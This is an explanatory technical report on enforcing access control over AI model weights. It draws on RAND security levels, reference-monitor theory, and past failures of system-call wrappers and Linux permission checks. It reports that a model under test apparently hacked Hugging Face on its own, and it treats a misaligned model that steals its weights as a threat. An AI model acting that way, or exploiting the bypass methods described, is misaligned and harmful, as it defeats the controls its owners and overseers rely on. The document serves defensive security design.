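# Architectures for enforcing access control over AI model weights

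## Model weights, the software that serves them, and the permissions at stake

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. A large language model consists of hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, a description of how they fit together (the architecture), and a comparatively small amount of code. Anyone who holds the weights and the architecture can run the model without the owner's involvement. Access control over weights means deciding who may do what with them and enforcing those decisions on real machines.

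Many systems ordinarily share the job of controlling access to model weights, including account management, network rules, disk encryption and operating system file permissions. Some newer designs give this job to a single layer between the weights and the software that serves the model. The layer checks every use of the weights. Some parts of these designs are in commercial use, some are prototypes and some exist only on paper. It is still unclear whether such a layer can enforce permissions that the serving software, the layer's own code and its administrators cannot bypass.

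Weights merit particular protection because they are expensive to produce but cheap to use. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a US policy research organisation, compared reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra with an estimated half a cent or less to generate a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) from existing weights. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but RAND thought this harder to keep secret than the weights, whose structure may reveal it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that stolen weights can be used immediately, without further research. The thief can also fine-tune the model (train it further) for their own purposes.

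The owner also cannot revoke a stolen copy as they would a leaked password, because the copy runs on the thief's hardware, where the owner cannot log or limit its use. SecurityWeek noted that an attacker can copy the file and leave the original unaltered, so the owner may not learn of the theft. RAND reported in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly.

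The example used throughout is a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. Its weights take up one terabyte (1 TB), which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit network link in under 15 minutes.

### How a request travels

A customer's request arrives over an encrypted connection at an API gateway, a server at the edge of the company's network. The gateway looks up the request's API key and checks that the associated account may use the model and has not exceeded its quota. It may also run a filter over the text before passing the request further into the network. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, part of a 2026 guide, contains the standard advice for securing this part of the system: a unique key for each application, the minimum necessary privileges, and firewalls, gateways and network segmentation around the services.

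The gateway passes each request to the serving runtime, the software that loads the weights onto accelerators, usually GPUs, and computes answers. vLLM is a widely used open-source example. The runtime converts the text into tokens and batches the request with others, because reading the weights from memory is slow and one read can serve many customers. The accelerator then multiplies the numbers that represent the text by one weight matrix after another, producing a score for every possible next token. The runtime picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete, then returns the answer to the customer through the gateway.

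No step in handling a request gives the customer any weights, but the weights themselves reach the accelerator by a route that bypasses the gateway. Before the first request arrives, a process on the host (the ordinary computer to which the accelerator belongs) opens the weight file, decrypts it if necessary and writes the contents into accelerator memory. The 1 TB model usually needs several accelerators, each holding a share of the weights. The weights then stay in memory in readable form for as long as the service runs. In the usual arrangement, the runtime, any program that gains the runtime's privileges and the host's administrator can all read them. An attacker who gets code to run inside the runtime can therefore read them without an API key.

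Encrypting model weights in storage and on the network does not protect them while the model runs, because the runtime has to compute with decrypted numbers. Both kinds of encryption are among the controls that RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* ranks highest for weights at deployment. For running systems, the guide also names encryption in use, which requires hardware that supports a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of memory designed to be unreadable even by the host's operating system.

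### Five permissions

"Access to the model" can mean at least five permissions, and a company can grant each one separately. In the running example, a customer may ask the model questions, a researcher may fine-tune it, an operator may run the machines, and nobody may take the weights away.

| Permission | What it allows | Customer | Researcher | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Get answers from the model | Yes | Yes | No |
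| Load | Start the model on a machine | No | No | Yes |
| Copy | Obtain the weights themselves | No | No | No |
| Modify | Change the weights | No | Yes, by fine-tuning | No |
| Administer | Change the rules in this table | No | No | No |

A 2026 incident shows a breach of the first row, querying without permission. A worker at a contractor for Anthropic used that position to reach Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, and opened it to a small group of colleagues. The group had guessed the model's online location from the naming formats of earlier models. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, they gave it simple tasks, such as building websites, to avoid attention. Anthropic can end this kind of failure by closing the access, but that would not stop someone who had a copy of the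 weights.

Loading and copying both duplicate the bytes, but loading puts them into a machine that then answers queries, while copying gives them to a person. The "no" across the copy row is stricter than RAND's advice. RAND's 2024 advice would have allowed up to 20 people to make copies, each time with the approval of several others, and the 2026 guide's full list of controls on weights, also from RAND, recommends regular backups. A developer that opens a second data centre also needs a duplicate. So the rule in the example has to mean that no person can obtain the weights in readable form, though encrypted duplicates may exist if only an approved machine can decrypt them.

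Much of the difficulty also comes from the fact that one permission can give its holder another. RAND gives two examples. A seemingly harmless function that returns a single weight by its position can expose the model's weights if a program calls it a trillion times. And a researcher who may run the model with any loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors during training) and see the result can choose formulas whose results disclose the weights. This turns a permission to modify into a permission to copy, although no line of code copies anything. Permission to load can become permission to copy in a cruder way, because an operator who may start the model on any machine can pick one whose memory they can read.

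Somebody must hold the fifth permission, or the rules could never be changed. None of the three people in the example holds it, because an operator who could rewrite the table could grant themselves every other permission in it.

### The attackers, and RAND's five levels

An outsider starts with an API account or a stolen password and must find a way into the internal systems. An insider already has valid credentials and knows the systems. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much but broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk. The cloud operator owns the hosts on which a developer rents capacity, and its staff can replace the operating system under the runtime or open the machine, even if the contract forbids it. A state intelligence service can attack from any of these positions and has other means as well. Of the 38 routes to the weights that RAND catalogued, experts judged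 eight likely infeasible for criminals and insiders but likely feasible for state-level operations.

The fifth attacker is the model itself, if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model computes with its weights but cannot read them as a file, so to take them it would need tools, such as the ability to run code on the host or an engineer's credentials. Developers increasingly give models such tools so that they can do engineering work. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing acted on its own to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). The episode is a reason to treat models as potential attackers, but it is not evidence that they try to steal their own weights, since the target was another company's systems.

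RAND grades defences by the attackers they should stop:

- SL1 should stop amateurs, including experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2 should stop most professional opportunists, who make a moderate effort or choose no particular target.
- SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, the sort that the most capable countries can run more than 100 times a year.
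- SL5 concerns the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND claims only that a system at this level could "plausibly" stop most of them.

These levels are expert judgements based on interviews with about thirty specialists, workshops and published evidence of past attacks. RAND offers them for calibration, not as a standard to certify against. The experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. Sella Nevo, who led that work, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States was still years away from being able to protect its AI systems against hostile states, and proposed a government programme to close the gap. The scale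 also has no level for a misaligned model, which might combine an employee's access with the skill of a strong hacking group.

### What RAND advised in 2024 and in 2026

Two of RAND's urgent 2024 recommendations are directly relevant to a mediating layer. The first was to centralise all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems with access control. RAND called this a prerequisite for many other controls, because checks on the official copy do not protect a forgotten copy on a researcher's server. At SL2, several untracked copies may still exist inside the company network if the same protections cover them all. At SL3, employees can no longer make an extra copy for convenience.

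The second was to harden the interfaces through which people and programs use the weights. At SL3 nobody reads the weight file directly, and RAND describes three substitutes. One is a fixed set of functions that the security team has reviewed. For ordinary service, these take in text and return tokens. For fine-tuning, a pair of functions runs the model forwards and passes corrections backwards without returning weights. Another substitute lets researchers run any code they like in an environment whose total output per year stays below, for example, 1 percent of the size of the weights, or 10 gigabytes for the 1 TB model. The last is an isolated network in a guarded room, where engineers work freely but no device enters or leaves. Only the reviewed functions are a full mediating layer, because there the software checks what each use of the weights does, while the other two allow any use and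 restrict what gets out.

RAND acknowledged that much existing practice, including popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model), depends on full access to the weights and satisfies none of the three. Some of the experts held that weights cannot be defended unless the number of people authorised to access them is in the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. For the longer term, RAND wanted a device, still only a proposal in 2024, that would hold the weights and allow only inference, similar to the hardware security modules that banks and others use to hold cryptographic keys.

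The 2026 guidance adds more breadth than depth. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) covers AI systems of every kind. For weights, it recommends restricting access by role and privilege, keeping a central inventory of production models, and regularly checking hashes and digital signatures to confirm that nobody has altered the files. These checks matter for the modify permission, which the 2024 report largely left aside to concentrate on theft. The guide also recommends restricting a language model's own access to internal services and lists this control under insider threats, a small step towards treating the model as a possible attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rename the old scale "weight security levels" and add a second scale for algorithmic insights, the techniques used to build a model. They expect a company to protect its weights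 adequately before it adds the measures for insights, partly because weights can reveal some of those techniques.

The guide does not specify how to enforce access rules. In most companies, a rule that only certain roles may read the weights is a setting in an operating system or cloud console. It restricts everyone except those who can change the setting or read the underlying memory.

### Three meanings of "cannot be bypassed"

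Vendors and researchers often describe a control as impossible to bypass. This can refer to three different claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

It can mean that other software cannot bypass the layer. In the running example, the serving runtime, backup scripts and debuggers can reach the 1 TB of weights only through the check. Whether this is true depends on how the whole system is arranged, so a single forgotten path makes the claim false, however good the layer is.

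It can mean that the layer's own code enforces the policy correctly. Even if every path leads through the layer, a mistake in its code could let a fine-tuning request return raw weights. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd's view that, against a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability". Its answer at SL3 was to keep the code that touches weights small and simple, with as little outside code as possible.

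Or it can mean that the layer's administrators cannot quietly change the policy. Even a layer that enforces the table above perfectly offers no protection against someone who can edit the table alone. Rules sometimes have to change, so the most a design can promise is that no one changes them alone or unseen. Nevo asks for something similar, that all interfaces to the weights, including those for insiders, be hardened against "unilateral modification" as well as theft.

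Each security guarantee has a trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software whose failure would break the guarantee. "Trusted" here means only that the guarantee depends on it. For the guarantee that nobody copies the weights, the ordinary arrangement has a very large trusted computing base: the accelerator and its firmware, the driver, the host's operating system, the serving runtime with every library it imports, and the tools that install all of these. The gateway matters little for this guarantee, because a broken gateway lets strangers query the model but doesn't give them the weights file. The serving runtime is the most problematic component because it is large and its developers constantly change it to make it faster. A mediating layer is meant to replace the runtime in the trusted computing base with something much smaller. Operating-system designers tried the same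 approach for files decades earlier and called the small component a reference monitor.

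## How operating systems make one layer check every access

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Locked rooms and protected communication lines could keep outsiders away from the machine. It was harder to protect against a malicious user with legitimate access, who could write and run programs that might take over the operating system, where all the security controls were. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the conclusions of a panel that studied this problem for the Air Force. A serving runtime poses much the same problem, because it has a legitimate reason to use the weights but may be under an attacker's control.

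### Anderson's reference monitor

The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of permitted uses. Anderson drew the list as a table, with subjects (users and running programs) down the side, objects (files, devices, programs) along the top and the permitted operations in the cells. The table of five permissions for the 1 TB model holds the same kind of information for one object, the weights.

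Anderson set three requirements for any real mechanism of this kind:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The check must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing. It must also always be invoked, and any exception enlarges the trusted computing base. Anderson argued that if the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.

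The check must be small because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. Attacking the system cannot establish this. Anderson noted that a team of hired attackers can reveal flaws, but if it finds none, the owner still doesn't know whether the system is secure. At the time, no such team was known to have failed.

The report tests a commercial system, Honeywell's HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system, against the three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a device, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran in a state where the processor suspended that confinement, so the machine did not always invoke the check. GCOS III had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, so treating it as part of the checking mechanism would have made the mechanism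 too large to verify. The system also failed the tamper-proofing requirement, since several penetration exercises had already succeeded.

The panel was more hopeful about single-purpose machines. It thought a secure query system was feasible on existing hardware, provided that users could only submit queries. The customer in the running example is in that position, and so is a researcher whom RAND's 2024 advice would limit to a fixed set of reviewed functions. The main remaining danger was a trap door, a hidden way around the checks left in the query software or the operating system below it. Anderson therefore wanted trustworthy people to write the security code in a controlled environment, and someone to examine the compilers or their output.

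Anderson treated identifying users, guarding the building and protecting the communication lines as tasks separate from the reference monitor, and assumed that the hardware worked properly.

### Four principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, so the paper offered principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Four of them apply directly to a reference monitor.

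Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder extended this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They also thought it required a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They distrusted any design that saves time by remembering earlier results, because permissions may have changed since.

Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. This matters for security because errors that open unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use, since honest users have no reason to try those paths. Finding them requires inspecting the code line by line, which is practical only if there is little code.

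The principle of fail-safe defaults is to refuse access unless a rule permits it. Suppose somebody installs a new backup tool and forgets to write a rule for it. If the layer refuses by default, the tool fails and its owner reports the problem. If the layer allows whatever no rule forbids, the tool copies 1 TB of weights, and no failure alerts anyone to the missing rule.

Least privilege means giving each program and user only the privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from a mistake and shortens the list of programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

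Saltzer and Schroeder called these principles warnings, not absolute rules. A design that violates one may still be sound, but the violation is a place for reviewers to look for problems. They also warned about permissions that change. To learn whether a user can read a file, one has to check whether the user can change the file's permissions, then whether the user can change who may change them, and so on.

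The same paper defines a protected subsystem as a collection of programs and data in which only those programs can touch the data directly, and outsiders can only call the programs at specified entry points. A mediating layer is a protected subsystem whose data are the weights. In one of the paper's examples, outsiders can obtain only the average of a file's contents. The paper adds that an outsider may be able to work out hidden data from such summaries. Outsiders may likewise be able to work out information about the weights from an AI model's answers.

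### One memory access and one file read

Saltzer and Schroeder explain enforcement with a simple machine. A register in the processor holds two numbers, a base and a bound. If the base is 40,000 and the bound is 10,000, the running program may use addresses 40,000 to 49,999, and hardware checks each address against that range before the request reaches memory.

The scheme would fail if the program could load its own numbers into the register, so the processor has a privileged bit and loads the register only when that bit is on. The program also must not be able to turn on the bit and keep running its own code. The only instruction that lets it turn on the bit therefore also transfers control to the supervisor (the core of the operating system, now usually called the kernel) at a planned entry point.

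Modern processors replace the two numbers with a page table, which divides memory into small pages, commonly of 4,096 bytes. Suppose a program asks for the byte at address 20,500:

1. The processor divides the address by the page size, which gives page 5 and position 20 within it.
2. It looks up entry 5 in the page table of that program. The entry says where the page lies in physical memory and whether the program may read it, write to it or run it as code.
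3. If the entry allows reading, the processor fetches the byte. Otherwise it stops the instruction and hands control to the kernel.

The program cannot specify a physical address, so it cannot refer to memory that its page table does not list. Only privileged code can set which page table the processor uses. The kernel keeps the tables in memory that ordinary programs cannot write to, and the processor enforces this with the same check it applies to their other memory accesses.

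To save time, the processor caches recent page-table lookups, which is the sort of remembered check that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. The cache is safe only if the kernel clears a page's entry whenever it withdraws that page. The page table also checks only the processor's accesses. A network card or a GPU can read the host's memory directly, so the machine needs a separate unit, the IOMMU, to check accesses by devices. Without it, mediation is incomplete however carefully the kernel manages its page tables.

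Reading a file adds software to the hardware check. Suppose that the serving runtime reads the weight file in the usual arrangement:

1. The runtime calls an "open" function in a standard library. The library puts a request number and the location of the file's name into registers and executes a system-call instruction.
2. The processor switches to privileged mode and jumps to an address that the kernel chose at start-up. This is the system-call gate. The runtime decides which request to make, but it cannot decide where in the kernel to begin.
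3. The kernel finds the file and compares the runtime's user account with the file's permissions. If they match, it records the open file in a table in its own memory and returns a small number, the file descriptor, that identifies the entry.
4. The runtime asks to read from that descriptor. The kernel confirms that the runtime opened the file for reading, then copies the contents into the runtime's memory.

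The runtime cannot access the disk directly, because the processor rejects disk-control instructions in unprivileged mode and the page table does not map the memory addresses used to control the disk. Without these restrictions, the runtime could bypass the permission check in step 3.

The example also shows the limits of this protection. On an ordinary Unix system, removing the runtime's permission after step 3 does not close the descriptor, so the runtime can keep reading. After step 4, the runtime holds the weights in its own memory, and file permissions no longer restrict what it does with them. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that few systems of their time kept any control over information after releasing it, and that those did so incompletely. File permissions therefore cannot let a program load the weights without also letting it copy them.

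### Checks that the caller can skip

A layer between a program and a resource can enforce access rules only if a mechanism beneath the program blocks every other path to the resource. Otherwise, programs can bypass the layer, and its checks apply only to those that choose to use it.

Early tools for controlling system calls replaced the standard library's functions with versions that checked a policy first. In *User Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition*, Jain and Sekar judged this approach easy to build and very efficient but unsuitable for security, because a program can execute the system-call instruction itself without calling the library.

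The same mistake is easy to make with weights. A developer might add a function to the runtime that asks a permission server before it opens the 1 TB file. But as long as the runtime's account can read the file, any other code in the runtime can open it without calling that function. Moving the function into a separate process doesn't fix this unless the developer also removes the runtime's permission to read the file. The kernel then blocks any direct attempt by the runtime to open it.

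Two recent papers acknowledge this dependence in their own designs for controlling AI agents. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a broker that changes cloud systems on an agent's behalf, but only after checking a certificate, signed by another service, that approves the particular change. He and Yu built a prototype for Amazon's cloud and for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. The paper notes that the certificate enforces nothing if the agent still holds its own credentials, or if the cloud accepts changes from anyone besides the broker. The guarantee also excludes emergency accounts for human administrators. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) specifies what an approval must contain before an agent may act on it, and leaves complete mediation to whoever deploys the system.

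### What each design puts in the trusted layer

Operating-system designers agreed fairly widely that some layer must check every access. They disagreed about how much else that layer should do.

| Design | Inside the trusted layer | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Multics rings | All code in the innermost ring | Less privileged programs, in outer rings |
| Hydra | Mechanisms for protection and for sharing the machine | Policies such as which jobs to favour |
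| Capability system | Storage and checking of unforgeable tickets | Programs that hold the tickets and pass them on |
| Microkernel | Separate memory areas, processor switching, messages | File systems, device drivers, network software |
| Exokernel | Ownership of memory pages, disk blocks and processor time | Nearly all management of those resources |
| Virtual machine monitor | Division of the hardware among virtual machines | Complete operating systems |

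Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric began developing in the 1960s, arranged privilege in concentric rings. A program could call code in a more privileged ring only through set entry points called gates, and on later machines the hardware checked each such call. Anderson thought systems of this type were the best starting point for building a secure system. But rings rank everyone in a single order of privilege, so if a model owner and a cloud operator distrust each other, neither can safely let the other have the more privileged ring.

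Hydra, a research system at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, is known for separating policy, the decision about what should happen, from mechanism, the means of making it happen. *Policy/Mechanism Separation in Hydra* (Levin, Cohen et al., 1975) explains how programs outside the kernel could set scheduling policy while the kernel switched between jobs. The separation was incomplete because consulting an outside program at every switch would have been too slow, so the kernel made the short-term choices itself, using parameters that the outside program had set.

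If a layer over model weights kept its rules separate from the code that enforces them, a company could change who may fine-tune a model without changing that code. Reviewers could examine the code once and each new rule separately, though the rules would still need their own protection.

Hydra also used capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's authority to use the object it names. The guard checks only the ticket, whereas an access list requires the guard to keep the names of everyone who may enter. The system therefore has to prevent programs from making their own tickets. A file descriptor works similarly, because the program holds only a number while the kernel keeps the real entry.

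Capabilities make least privilege easier to arrange. A runtime could hold a capability for "run this model on this input" and none for "read these bytes", so even an attacker in full control of the runtime could not request the bytes. But if holders may pass capabilities on, the owner may find it hard to tell who has access or to revoke it.

Microkernels shrink the privileged code by moving file systems and device drivers into ordinary processes. The best-known example for security is seL4, which has a machine-checked proof of its code. A file server that runs outside the kernel is still part of the trusted computing base if it handles readable weights, because a fault in the server can expose them. The server need not be trusted for secrecy if it handles only encrypted weights and never has the key.

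*Exokernel* (1995), by Engler, Kaashoek and O'Toole at MIT, introduced exokernels, in which the lowest layer records which application owns each page of memory or block of disk and prevents others from using it. Libraries inside each application handle everything else, including file systems and memory management, and each application can have its own libraries. To keep this fast, an exokernel does the slow authorisation work when an application first binds to a resource, so each later use needs only a simple check.

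This division partly suits model serving, because developers could change batching and memory management in the runtime without a new security review of the layer that checks access. But an exokernel gives an application direct access to the pages it owns, whereas the runtime must never read the weights. The layer would therefore have to perform the calculations on the weights itself, or have hardware do so where the runtime cannot read them.

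A virtual machine monitor, or hypervisor, gives each user what looks like a complete computer, with an operating system of the user's choice. Anderson had already suggested this as an alternative to building a new secure operating system. Popek and Goldberg worked out when it is possible in *Formal Requirements for Virtualizable Third Generation Architectures* (1974). They called an instruction sensitive if it can change the machine's resources or privileged state, or if its result depends on them. They called it privileged if it traps when an unprivileged program tries it, meaning that the processor stops the program and hands control to the monitor. If S is the set of sensitive instructions and P the set of privileged ones, then a monitor is possible whenever

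S ⊆ P.

This condition requires the monitor to gain control before any instruction that matters can run, which is complete mediation applied to a processor. The original x86 design, the basis of most personal computers and servers, did not meet it. One x86 instruction could change whether the processor responds to interrupts (signals from devices), but in unprivileged mode the processor silently ignored that part of the instruction instead of trapping. Engineers first worked around such instructions by rewriting programs as they ran, and Intel and AMD later added hardware support. A hypervisor designer can check that mediation is complete by going through a finite list of instructions, but few software interfaces have such a definite list.

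### Why designers keep a shared interface weak

*On the Hourglass Model* (Beck, 2019) gives a formal reason for keeping the common layer of a system small. Its main example is the Internet, where many applications sit above the Internet Protocol and many kinds of network sit below it, with the protocol as the narrow waist of the hourglass. The protocol guarantees very little, not even that data will arrive, so almost any network can support it.

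Beck compares interfaces by logical strength. Interface A is weaker than interface B if B's guarantees imply all of A's. Any system that supports B then also supports A, so the weaker interface can run on at least as many systems. Any application that runs on A also runs on B, so the weaker interface supports at most as many applications. Beck advises designers to choose the weakest interface that still supports the applications they consider necessary. One of his examples is the Unix "fork" operation, which creates a new process as a near copy of its parent. It offers no choice about the new process's attributes, which made it weak enough for the system to let ordinary programs use it.

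A layer over weights could likewise offer only one operation, which takes a batch of inputs and returns answers, and many kinds of accelerator could support it. Fine-tuning also needs a way to pass corrections back through the model, and interpretability research needs intermediate results. Adding either would make the interface stronger and harder to support. Beck's argument is about what systems can support and doesn't directly address secrecy, but every extra operation also gives reviewers more code to check and attackers one more to combine with the others.

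However, if the interface is too limited for the researchers' work, someone will probably create an exception for them, and that exception may allow access that bypasses the layer. This is a realistic worry because some research tools already depend on full access to the weights.

### Checking one thing and using another

The Unix system-call interface falls far short of Beck's ideal, and several research groups and companies tried to add a security layer to it. Their wrappers intercepted system calls on the way into the kernel and allowed or refused each one according to a policy. A program could not avoid these wrappers by calling the kernel directly instead of through a library.

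*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes what went wrong over several versions of one such tool, Janus. Its kernel module paused each sensitive call while a separate program decided whether to allow it. Some failures came from indirect paths. A program that Janus forbade to open files could still create one by crashing, because the kernel writes a crashed program's memory to disk. Programs could also pass open files to each other through a communication channel that a designer might forget to check. Crash dumps are also a risk to weights in themselves, because the dump of a process that holds weights contains them.

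Janus also kept its own record of operating system state, including which network protocol each connection used. It missed a system call that could reassign the connections, so a program could break the network policy while the record still looked correct. Experienced Unix programmers had written that code and several other people had read it, but the error survived for several years, until a rewrite. Garfinkel fixed the problem by querying the kernel for the current state instead of keeping a second copy.

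Other failures came from timing. Janus read a file name from the program's memory and approved it, then the kernel read the name again to carry out the call. If another thread (a strand of the same program running in parallel) changed the name in between, the kernel opened a different file from the one Janus had approved. The fix was to copy the name into kernel memory once, then check and use that copy. The code for this made up about a quarter of a kernel module of fewer than 2,000 lines. Copying did not solve every timing problem, and Janus did not support programs with several threads.

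Even refusing a request could do harm. Some programs start with full administrative rights and then ask the system to remove them. When a wrapper refused that request, many of these programs did not notice and kept running with full rights. Garfinkel recommended allowing such requests or stopping the program. Setting fail-safe defaults therefore requires some knowledge of what a refusal will do.

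*Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) showed that timing failures were common and practical to exploit. Watson examined three systems on Unix-like operating systems. In one of them, the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit, 16 of the 23 relevant wrappers had at least one such weakness. He bypassed access rules, broke out of a network restriction meant to contain programs with full administrative rights, and made an audit log record commands other than those that ran. The gap between check and use in the toolkit often lasted only 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, less than five microseconds on his machine, yet his attacks on all three systems succeeded every time.

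Watson argued that a wrapper only looks like a reference monitor. It sits between the program and the resource, but the wrapper and the kernel read the request separately, so the request can change between the two reads. Several proposed repairs fell short. Locking the memory that held the request could disrupt legitimate programs that used the same memory for something else, and the one system that tried it had gaps in the locking. Checking again after the call had the same timing problem. Watson concluded that designers had to rethink how they extend a kernel's security. The subject is still open, and *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) returned to the pitfalls of intercepting system calls.

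A layer that controls access to weights could have the same gap. If it verifies the hash of a weight file and the runtime then opens the file by name, someone could swap the file between the two steps. To prevent this, the layer has to give the runtime the same bytes it verified.

### Checks missing from the Linux kernel

One way to close the gap is to put each check inside the kernel, next to the operation it protects. The Linux Security Modules framework does this with hooks, points in the kernel's code that call whichever security policy the administrator has installed. Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002), in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, judged this safer and faster than intercepting system calls. However, the checks are then spread through the kernel, so it is harder to verify that none is missing.

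The same three researchers, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, then searched for missing checks automatically in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (2002), using a program that examines source code without running it. They labelled every sensitive object, such as an open file, "unchecked" when the kernel first obtained it, and a hook changed the label to "checked". Functions that performed sensitive operations accepted only checked objects. The tool reported an error if an unchecked object could reach such a function by any route through the code.

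The tool reported 524 errors in four parts of Linux 2.4.9, 431 of them in the networking code. Most were false alarms. Many came from harmless functions, such as those that count how many programs are using a file, and excluding these functions by hand left 126 reported errors. The tool could also miss real errors, because it ignored some variables and could not follow certain assignments.

The researchers demonstrated an attack on one of the errors. When a program asked to lock a file, the hook checked the file, but the kernel then looked it up a second time by its descriptor number. Between the two lookups, a program could make the number refer to a different file and lock one that the policy should have protected. Some login programs lock a shared file that everyone can read, so an attacker might be able to interfere with them this way. Ordinary testing would probably have missed the flaw,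 because legitimate programs don't switch files between the lookups. The researchers sent the developers a patch, and later kernels included it.

Another finding concerned file mapping, in which a program asks the kernel to make a file's contents appear directly in the program's memory. The kernel ran no further hook when it later fetched parts of the file, so the program kept its access even after an administrator changed the file's security settings. Instead of patching this, the Linux developers decided that checks on each read were optional and would not cover mapped files, and they documented the inconsistency.

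Loading weights onto an accelerator resembles mapping a file. A check at loading time does not establish that the permission still holds a week later, while the weights are still in memory. The layer can withdraw the permission only if it can stop the computation and clear the memory.

Missing checks remain a problem despite better tools. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Permission Check Analysis for Linux Kernel*, counted hundreds of permission checks among millions of lines of kernel code and found them difficult to verify at that scale. A layer that controls access to model weights can have far fewer operations to check, provided its designers resist adding more.

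### Questions to put to any layer over weights

The following questions apply whether the layer is a process, a hypervisor or a chip.

- **Paths:** Which people, programs and devices can reach readable weights without passing the layer? The answer has to cover start-up, backups, crash dumps, debugging and repair.
- **Enforcement from below:** What closes each of those paths, and can the serving runtime or the host's administrator switch it off?
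- **Size:** How much code and hardware must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, including anything exempt from the check?
- **Tampering:** Who can alter or replace the layer, and who builds it?
- **Identity:** How does the layer establish which person or program is making a request?
- **Check and use:** Does the layer act on the same bytes and the same request that it checked?
- **Withdrawal:** Which earlier decisions does the layer rely on, and how quickly can the owner cancel them once the model is running?
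- **Failure:** If the layer crashes, loses its connection or finds no rule for a request, does it refuse? What does the refusal do to the programs that depend on it?
- **Operations:** What exactly can a caller ask for, and could a permitted series of requests add up to a copy of the weights?
- **Rules:** Who can change the permissions, and who can change that list of people?

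## Which rules a layer can enforce, and what a proof of it covers

A layer can enforce the rule "never load the weights without an approval" by refusing any request that lacks one. Even a well-built layer cannot enforce "never let information about the weights out" by refusing requests, unless it refuses nearly everything. Even when a rule is enforceable, the layer's code has to be correct. Mathematical proof can exclude many mistakes in that code, but so far this has worked mainly for small programs.

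### Rules that a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and stop it just before one that would break a rule. Reference monitors, firewalls and most other operating-system protections work this way. Such a monitor has information about what the program has done so far, but not about what it will do later or would have done with different data.

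Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. (The term comes from program verification and has nothing to do with AI safety.) A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite step and nothing later can undo it. Let s be a run of the program, possibly endless, let s[..i] be its first i steps, and let G be the set of runs that obey the rule. Then G is a safety property if, for every run s,

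s ∉ G ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation t, s[..i]t ∉ G.

"No load without a valid approval" meets this definition. The violation happens at the unapproved load, and a later approval does not undo it. "Every approved load eventually takes place" does not meet it, because at any moment the load may still happen. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid a seller, and a monitor can block everything the seller does except deliver but cannot make the seller deliver.

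Schneider wrote such rules as security automata, small machines that change state as the program runs and have no transition for a forbidden step. The following automaton covers one model on one machine, with approvals that are good for a single load:

| State | Valid approval arrives | Approval expires or the owner withdraws it | Load | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval (start) | Go to "Approved" | Stay | Halt the program | Stay |
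| Approved | Stay | Go to "No approval" | Allow, then go to "No approval" | Stay |

The automaton catches only the operations that its definition of "load" includes. Schneider pointed out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it, and a rule against sending has to cover them all. For weights, "load" has to include opening the file, restoring a saved memory image, and copying weights from one accelerator to another.

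Like any reference monitor, the monitor must also see every relevant step and be safe from tampering. It must be able to stop any violation of the rule, which is impossible if the violation consists of time passing. Schneider's example is a limit, in seconds, on how long a user may wait for a resource. This is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the program, because time continues to pass. An owner who wants the weights erased from accelerator memory within 60 seconds of withdrawing permission faces a similar difficulty, because halting the runtime does not clear the memory. Monitors that can insert or suppress actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

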